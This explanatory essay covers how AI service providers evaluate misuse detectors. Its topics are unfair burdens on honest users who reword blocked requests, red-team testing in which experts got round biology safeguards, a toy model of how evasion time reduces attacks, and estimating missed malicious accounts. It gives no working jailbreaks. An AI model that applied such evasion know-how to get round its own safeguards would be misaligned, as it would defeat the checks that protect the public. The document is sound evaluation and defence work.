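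Groups can also differ in their starting scores. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* examines 301,536 US credit scores and finds that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the cut-off to resist manipulation increased the difference in burden between the groups, though this result relies on an assumption about how hard it is to raise a score. The paper also gives the example of grammatical errors in a job application, which may indicate carelessness in a native speaker but not in someone writing in a second language. A detector that treats unusual phrasing as suspicious could misjudge second-language writers in the same way.

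Groups flagged at the same rate can still face unequal burdens. If a detector flags 1% of each group, but one group's flagged users score 1 point over the cut-off and the other's score 10 points over, those in the second group must lower their scores much more to avoid being flagged. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, show that standard fairness rules can leave this difference in place. They add a limit on how much the effort needed to change a classification can differ between groups, which reduced that effort for the minority group on two financial datasets.

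### When honest users disguise their requests

Some honest people manipulate a detector because it keeps misclassifying what they write. Keswani and Celis describe Black activists whose social media posts were censored just for mentioning terms associated with race. To avoid this, activists changed words or posted screenshots instead of text. The posts were inoffensive before and after, so these changes corrected the detector's mistake, but they took time and effort that other users didn't have to spend.

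Apparent manipulation, such as rewording a request after a block, is weak evidence of malice when almost all users are honest. Suppose 60% of malicious users and 2% of honest ones reword a blocked request, a likelihood ratio of 30. In a population with 100 malicious accounts and 999,900 honest ones, 60 malicious users and about 20,000 honest ones would do so, and only 0.3% of those who reworded a request would be malicious. If a detector wrongly blocks one group so often that 30% of the group's honest members reword their requests, the ratio for that group falls to 2, and rewording becomes much weaker evidence against its members.

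Penalising rewording would punish honest users again for the detector's original mistake. It is better to compare what the user was trying to get before and after the change. A security engineer who removes an alarming word and still asks for help fixing a flaw has probably corrected a misunderstanding. Someone who keeps looking for new ways to request a prohibited attack has given stronger evidence of misuse. Other kinds of manipulation, such as using a stolen payment card, also deserve more weight than rewording because honest users rarely need them to avoid a false positive.

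Users' rewording can also help the provider find classifier errors. If many accounts with ordinary histories stop using the same term after being blocked, the classifier may be giving that term too much weight. The provider could check a sample of the blocked requests and correct the classifier so that honest users don't have to avoid the term.

Keswani and Celis argue that manipulation gives people a way to challenge unfair decisions, and that everyone should have an equal opportunity to use it. But malicious users of an AI service can reword requests just as easily as honest ones. An appeal is a better remedy if it asks for evidence that honest users can supply more easily than malicious ones, such as the context of a project. It also records the mistake, whereas the provider may not learn that it blocked an honest request if the user successfully rewords it.

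### Testing against people who adapt

Running a detector on a fixed set of harmful requests takes little work and makes it easy to compare versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But a fixed set of questions doesn't test what happens when a user tries again after a refusal. A system that refuses 96 of 100 questions passes this test even if simple rewording would get answers to all of them.

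The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends using fixed tests, automated attacks and red teams, which are groups that try to defeat the safeguards and can adapt. Developers should first state what the safeguards have to prevent and which attackers they are considering, then list the safeguards and collect evidence about them. Outside organisations should gather or check some of this evidence. Finally, developers should plan regular reassessments and explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

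A red team has far fewer people and less time than the attackers a public service may face. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends compensating by giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening the thresholds. It also recommends keeping testers separate from the people who built the safeguards, since otherwise both groups may overlook the same weaknesses.

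The amount of effort needed for evasion can reveal differences that a success rate hides. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For each system, expert testers found a way to get answers to a wide range of prohibited biology questions. This took 10 minutes and a publicly known method for one system, but over 7 hours and a new method for the other. The institute had evaded the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection outside biology was often much weaker.

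These times measure how hard it is to discover a method, not to use it. If someone publishes a method that took 7 hours to find, the next person may need only minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore let their red team look for methods online and buy them, as a malicious user could.

The hypothetical developer records how many harmful requests each tester completes for a given amount of time spent on evasion. To keep bans from interrupting the test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it, which a separate team measures, to their total. For example, a tester who completes ten requests in 20 hours and would have lost three accounts, each taking 8 hours to replace, is recorded as taking 44 hours.

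The developer then estimates how many attacks this delay would prevent. In the model, p_pre(t) is an attacker's chance of success after time t with an unprotected AI system, and p_post(t) is the chance with safeguards. If Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day without safeguards and E(r) is the time it takes to evade them for r requests, then:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Suppose an attack takes 100 requests, and an attacker who completes them has a 10% chance of success. At 5 requests a day, this takes 20 days without safeguards, or 80 days if evading them adds 60. Suppose also that 100 people attempt an attack each year, of whom 50 would persist for 20 days but only 5 for 80. If people who stop early always fail and extra time doesn't improve the odds, safeguards reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 5 a year to 0.5. If 0.2 a year would have succeeded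 without any AI, the number attributable to the AI system falls from 4.8 to 0.3.

The model turns a red team's result into an estimate that can inform a decision, but Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that safeguards affect attackers only by taking up their time, and it works poorly when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. Someone could also discover an easy way around the safeguards after release. In a simulation of that event with example settings, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so the hypothetical developer's promise to respond within one month was fast enough. The developer would need to respond sooner to attacks that cause harm more quickly.

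A red team's result also doesn't show how often a detector flags honest users. A detector that blocked everything would be impossible to evade, so the provider should report the detector's false-positive rate at the threshold the red team tested. GovAI recommends reporting both robustness and false positives on harmless requests, and notes that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model itself, not access controls or monitoring after release. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimal standard, based on readily available attacks, that even several leading models do not meet.

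### Estimating misses after release

Once a detector is in use, reviewing its flags shows how many are wrong but not how many malicious accounts it missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged accounts can help estimate that number, but misuse is so rare that a small sample reveals little. With a threshold of 7 in the earlier example, 25 malicious accounts remain among about 998,000 unflagged ones. A sample of 10,000 has a 78% chance of containing none of them. If it contained none, the 95% upper confidence limit would still be about 300 missed accounts.

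The provider can improve its chances by sampling more heavily from accounts that score just below the threshold, or by using outside reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting ways around their safeguards. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, an organisation that tests models for developers, also reports that companies dispute the severity of findings and don't guarantee that they will act.

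Outside reports can also help estimate the detection rate. If tips lead investigators to 20 malicious accounts and the detector had already flagged 15 of them, it appears to catch about 75%. But this works only if the tips and the detector find accounts independently. If both mostly find careless malicious users, a detector that catches 75% of all malicious users may already have flagged 19 of the 20, and the provider would wrongly conclude that it catches 95%.
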